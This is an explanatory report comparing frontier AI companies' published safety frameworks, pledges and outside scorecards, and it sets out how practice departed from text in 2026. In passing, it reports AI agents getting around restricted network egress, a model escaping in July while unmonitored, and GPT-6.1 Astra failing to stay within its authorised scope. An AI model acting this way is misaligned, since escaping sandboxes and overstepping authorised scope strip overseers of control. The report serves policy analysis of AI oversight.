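The accord resembles a short version of the internal checks described above, plus an outside auditor. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories only "believe each company should implement" the controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

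The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, suggesting that because the commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks them. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, but deception would be hard to prove if a company had only stated a belief about what companies should do. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

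The accord's deadlines may matter more than its wording. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a White House task force and the companies agreed on them in December. The companies should have safety teams and outside evaluators in place by the end of the year, and internal controls and board committees a month later. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. But outsiders will be able to check whether each of the six companies has named an evaluator and a committee, which is easier than judging whether its controls are "robust". Researchers could then score the companies as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 pledges.

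The Dumfries House Principles are much broader but commit the companies to less. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten. One describes AI as an essential engine of human progress, which requires nothing of the companies. Another is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or liberty. This is a serious commitment for a company that sells AI to armies, courts or hospitals, but the principles don't specify how much a human must do before a decision counts as theirs. The document is explicitly not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

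## How published frameworks compare with the proposals

Companies revise their frameworks often, and published comparisons can go out of date within months. These are the latest known versions at five large developers:

| Developer | Framework | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |
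| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025, with changes in April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Current in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Current in December 2025 |

In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still listed 3.4 as the newest version of Anthropic's framework. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to publish a framework, so Meta and xAI may well have revised theirs since December 2025.

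OpenAI wrote its second framework mainly for regulators. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage and no deaths would therefore count as severe only under the newer framework.

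Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the older document, its Preparedness Framework, because the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a version that would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The company was still working on rules for training in late September, and it described its new practices in a policy post in November. No new Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared, so OpenAI's main framework still dates from a time when the company believed that none of its models could pose a severe risk, even without safeguards.

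### Who has published nothing

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one. The other eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some may have published one since, and any that signed the EU's code may have given regulators a framework that the public hasn't seen.

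METR's list contained no Chinese company. It lacked the only three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which never signed. Seventeen Chinese companies made a domestic pledge that resembles the Seoul text, but outsiders can't learn from a shared pledge which abilities would make a particular company hold back a model. This gap is significant because Moonshot's Kimi K3 has open weights and completed AISI's simulated network attack once.

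### What the twelve contain

METR recorded which common elements it could find in each framework:

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
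| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had every element METR looked for. METR's count sets a low bar, so the industry may be less uniform than the count suggests. For accountability, METR looked for intentions to set up oversight, which almost any company can state. The count also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the general promise to pause and kept narrower ones.

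### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same twelve companies for the research group SaferAI and reached a much harsher verdict. They asked whether an outsider could predict from a framework what the company would do, and later check whether the company had done it.

They wrote and weighted 65 criteria and scored every company on each, giving 780 scores. With each score they published their reasoning, a suggested improvement, and any relevant quotation from the framework. One criterion is having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75 percent for describing such a role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25 percent for mentioning a related role without much detail, and the median score was zero.

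Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a framework would get if it copied the best-scoring company on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
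| Treating risks, through safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The combined score of 54 percent is almost exactly the average of the four figures in the last column, so the dimensions appear to carry equal weight. If so, a company at the median in every dimension could raise its total from about 18 to 32 percent by copying its peers' best governance clauses. It would then nearly match Anthropic without running more tests or strengthening any safeguard. Better governance should eventually improve the tests, but the total is not a measure of how well a company's safeguards work.

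Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list, usually weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe how the company would notice other dangers. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Frameworks refer to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving measurable conditions for either. Safeguards against loss of control were also very limited, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

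These scores rate published documents, so a well-written framework would score well even if the company ignored it, and excellent unpublished procedures would earn no credit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement. They scored Anthropic's framework before its 2026 rewrite, which could have raised or lowered the result because the new version promises less about pausing and about specific future protections, but more about public reports and outside review.

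According to Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains and covers many safety practices that a published framework might not mention. A company's result on the index can therefore differ from an assessment of its framework without either being wrong.

### Is aviation a fair comparison?

SaferAI took its standards from aviation, nuclear power, finance and similar industries, reasoning that people may expect the same assurance from AI companies. The low scores were partly predictable, because Simeon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had complained in 2023 that safety frameworks left out the basics of risk management. The study's criteria also adapt a risk management framework that he and others had proposed earlier in 2025.

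A company can meet the criterion on risk tolerance with a number or with a verbal condition, provided someone could check whether the condition held. Inventing a number would make a company's framework tidier but wouldn't make the company safer, and AI developers have almost no record of catastrophes on which to base a real one. An aviation regulator can ask for a failure rate of one in a billion because engineers have decades of flights and failures to learn from.

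The lack of experience also supports the demand for more planning. Aviation became safer by learning from crashes, which were limited in scale. Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI disasters could be irreversible or global, so companies may not get the chance to learn from them. They concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

Comparing a framework with those of other AI companies is fairer than comparing it with a perfect score, because competitors can't easily claim that a clause is impossible to write if one developer has already written it. But the study can't show that the developer kept to the clause, or that the best clauses from twelve frameworks would work together.

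### Five frameworks side by side

The next table compares the five large developers' frameworks with the practices proposed in earlier sections. "Present" means that METR found a relevant clause in December 2025, but it does not indicate how firm the clause was.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Promised, but none for cyberattacks | Promised: High and Critical levels in three areas | Promised: "critical capability levels" | Promised, for cyber, chemical and biological threats only | With conditions: thresholds xAI "may utilize" |
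| Test timing | Promised, through risk reports every three to six months | Promised before release; earlier if forecasts justify it | Present | Present | Absent |
| Safeguards | Promised for known weapons; less definite above that | Promised before release at High, and during development at Critical | Present | Present | Present |
| Holding back a release | With conditions that depend on competitors | Promised, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless | With conditions: other public models affect the decision | Present | Present |
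| Stopping development | With conditions that depend on competitors | Promised at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Present | Promised if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" | Absent |

In the excerpts that METR quotes, Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor has already released a model with the same capability, Meta could argue that its own does not uniquely enable the scenario. Meta could then reach the same result as OpenAI's clause about careless rivals without announcing that it had relaxed a requirement.

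xAI's wording is weaker still, because a company that "may" use a threshold hasn't promised to use it. This is a pity, since xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores, which outsiders could check more easily than most companies' verbal thresholds.

METR's count doesn't separate out internal use, staged release or evaluation by outsiders. On these, and on public reporting, the texts of Anthropic and OpenAI compare as follows:

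| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | With conditions: an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic judges the model significantly riskier than its public ones | With conditions: misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at High for cyber, and wider safeguards at Critical |
| Staged or restricted release | Checks on trusted users who are exempt from classifiers; no evident promise to release in stages | Optional: OpenAI may argue that restricted access makes a release safe |
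| Outside evaluation | With conditions: compulsory for some heavily redacted reports; a yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | With conditions: if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted, and "when available and feasible" |
| Public reporting | Promised, with redactions | Promised for major deployments, including test results and the reasons for release, with redactions |

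The frameworks' wording is firmest for things the companies already did, such as testing a model before release and publishing some of the results. It gets looser for promises that are more expensive or give outsiders more influence. OpenAI's newer framework is no firmer about outsiders, since OpenAI writes there that it "may" seek their input on its risk assessments and safeguards.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the main exception, because it requires the company to "halt further development" without reference to competitors. But OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical and sets the standard for ending the halt.

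OpenAI decides in two steps whether a model has crossed a threshold. It first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. If a model reaches one of these marks, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend treating the threshold as crossed or ask for a deeper investigation, which might include laboratory studies or outside testers. The determination then rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Setting the marks in advance makes a bad result harder to overlook, but it doesn't determine what the company concludes from that result.

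Rules on internal use are weakest for AI self-improvement, where one would expect them to be strictest. OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would do its most important work inside the company. At that level, however, OpenAI's framework specifically requires only security controls, and its rule about large-scale internal use appears under cyberattacks. The framework also provides for a separate report on misalignment safeguards once a model is rated High in any area, which partly fills the gap.

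### Text and practice in 2026

OpenAI's safety practices now go well beyond its frameworks, and the Preparedness Framework includes none of the measures described here. OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet and requires a safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents. It has also signed agreements to bring in outside assessors, which Mowshowitz notes it was not forced to do. In its new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute.

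OpenAI promises to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework. If it dropped a practice that it had described only in a post on its website, it would not have to tell anyone. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear explanation, and outsiders can detect such changes only when the original commitment is written down somewhere stable.

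In other respects OpenAI did less than its documents suggested. The Frontier Governance Framework lists running models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default" as a security measure, meaning that the system limits their outgoing connections. OpenAI published this on 28 May 2026, two days after agents had reached the internet through a shared service. The statement may have been accurate, since OpenAI had restricted the connections, but readers had no way of knowing that agents could get around the restriction.

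OpenAI also had no monitoring on the model that escaped in July. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training, which it considered riskiest, and left out some other jobs in which models used tools. The framework's rule on large-scale internal deployment would have covered these jobs only if a test counts as deployment, which is unclear from the text.

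GPT-6 Astra tested OpenAI's rule for Critical models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, apparently under the old text, and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards elsewhere. It required its strictest security for Astra in August, and *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The rule doesn't say where the standard has to appear, so this may satisfy its wording. But it would mean that OpenAI wrote the standard for a model it already had and wanted to release within weeks, which early commitments are meant to prevent.

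The same framework supports some of OpenAI's pauses more than its thresholds alone would suggest. It requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, which arguably covered Astra in August. One argument a report on misalignment safeguards can use is that the model consistently follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra would have undermined that argument because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

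Anthropic also did more than its policy required. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the policy did not require a case about the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had become difficult to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made regular risk reports compulsory. This is probably the best way for a framework to develop, since the company had tried the practice before promising it.

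Anthropic fell short most clearly on known chemical and biological weapons. It promises to maintain its protections against them regardless of what competitors do, which is one of the few such promises it makes, yet it took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. Even a firm promise like this is of limited use unless someone regularly tests whether the company is keeping it.

ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a court would have to decide whether "restricted egress by default" commits OpenAI to keeping agents off the internet or only to trying to.

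### The companies' case for flexibility

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that they can't write detailed rules for models and attacks that don't exist yet. Anthropic says it learned this from a year under its first policy, when it missed some of its own requirements and concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track compliance. It also thinks ambitious goals can push its teams to work faster, and it designed its safety roadmap to keep that benefit without making every goal a hard commitment.

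OpenAI's reasons are partly commercial. Better reasoning methods let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and wants quick automated tests for every release, with slower studies only when needed. It describes its example safeguards as illustrations rather than a checklist, and its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

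These reasons justify leaving some technical details open, but they don't justify vagueness about who can stop a release, when a report is due, or whether an auditor reports to the board. SaferAI's figures suggest that companies have been vague about these points too. Governance has the highest combined score, at 75 percent, and the largest gap between that score and the median, so it is where the typical framework lags furthest behind its best competitors. It may also be the area that requires the least new research, since Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

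The other argument for flexibility is competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the general promise to pause. OpenAI has begun to outline a possible common standard. The news site People Matters reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would raise these limits as safety methods improve, and before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would give priority to monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

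OpenAI suggests comparing models by their perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. It is easy to measure, and companies could compare results if they all used the same unseen text. But like a threshold based on computing power, it doesn't show whether a model can break into a network or help design a pathogen. Developers could use it to decide when to run more demanding tests, but they would still need thresholds for specific dangers. Their frameworks already contain such thresholds, and Anthropic once planned to add them for cyberattacks.
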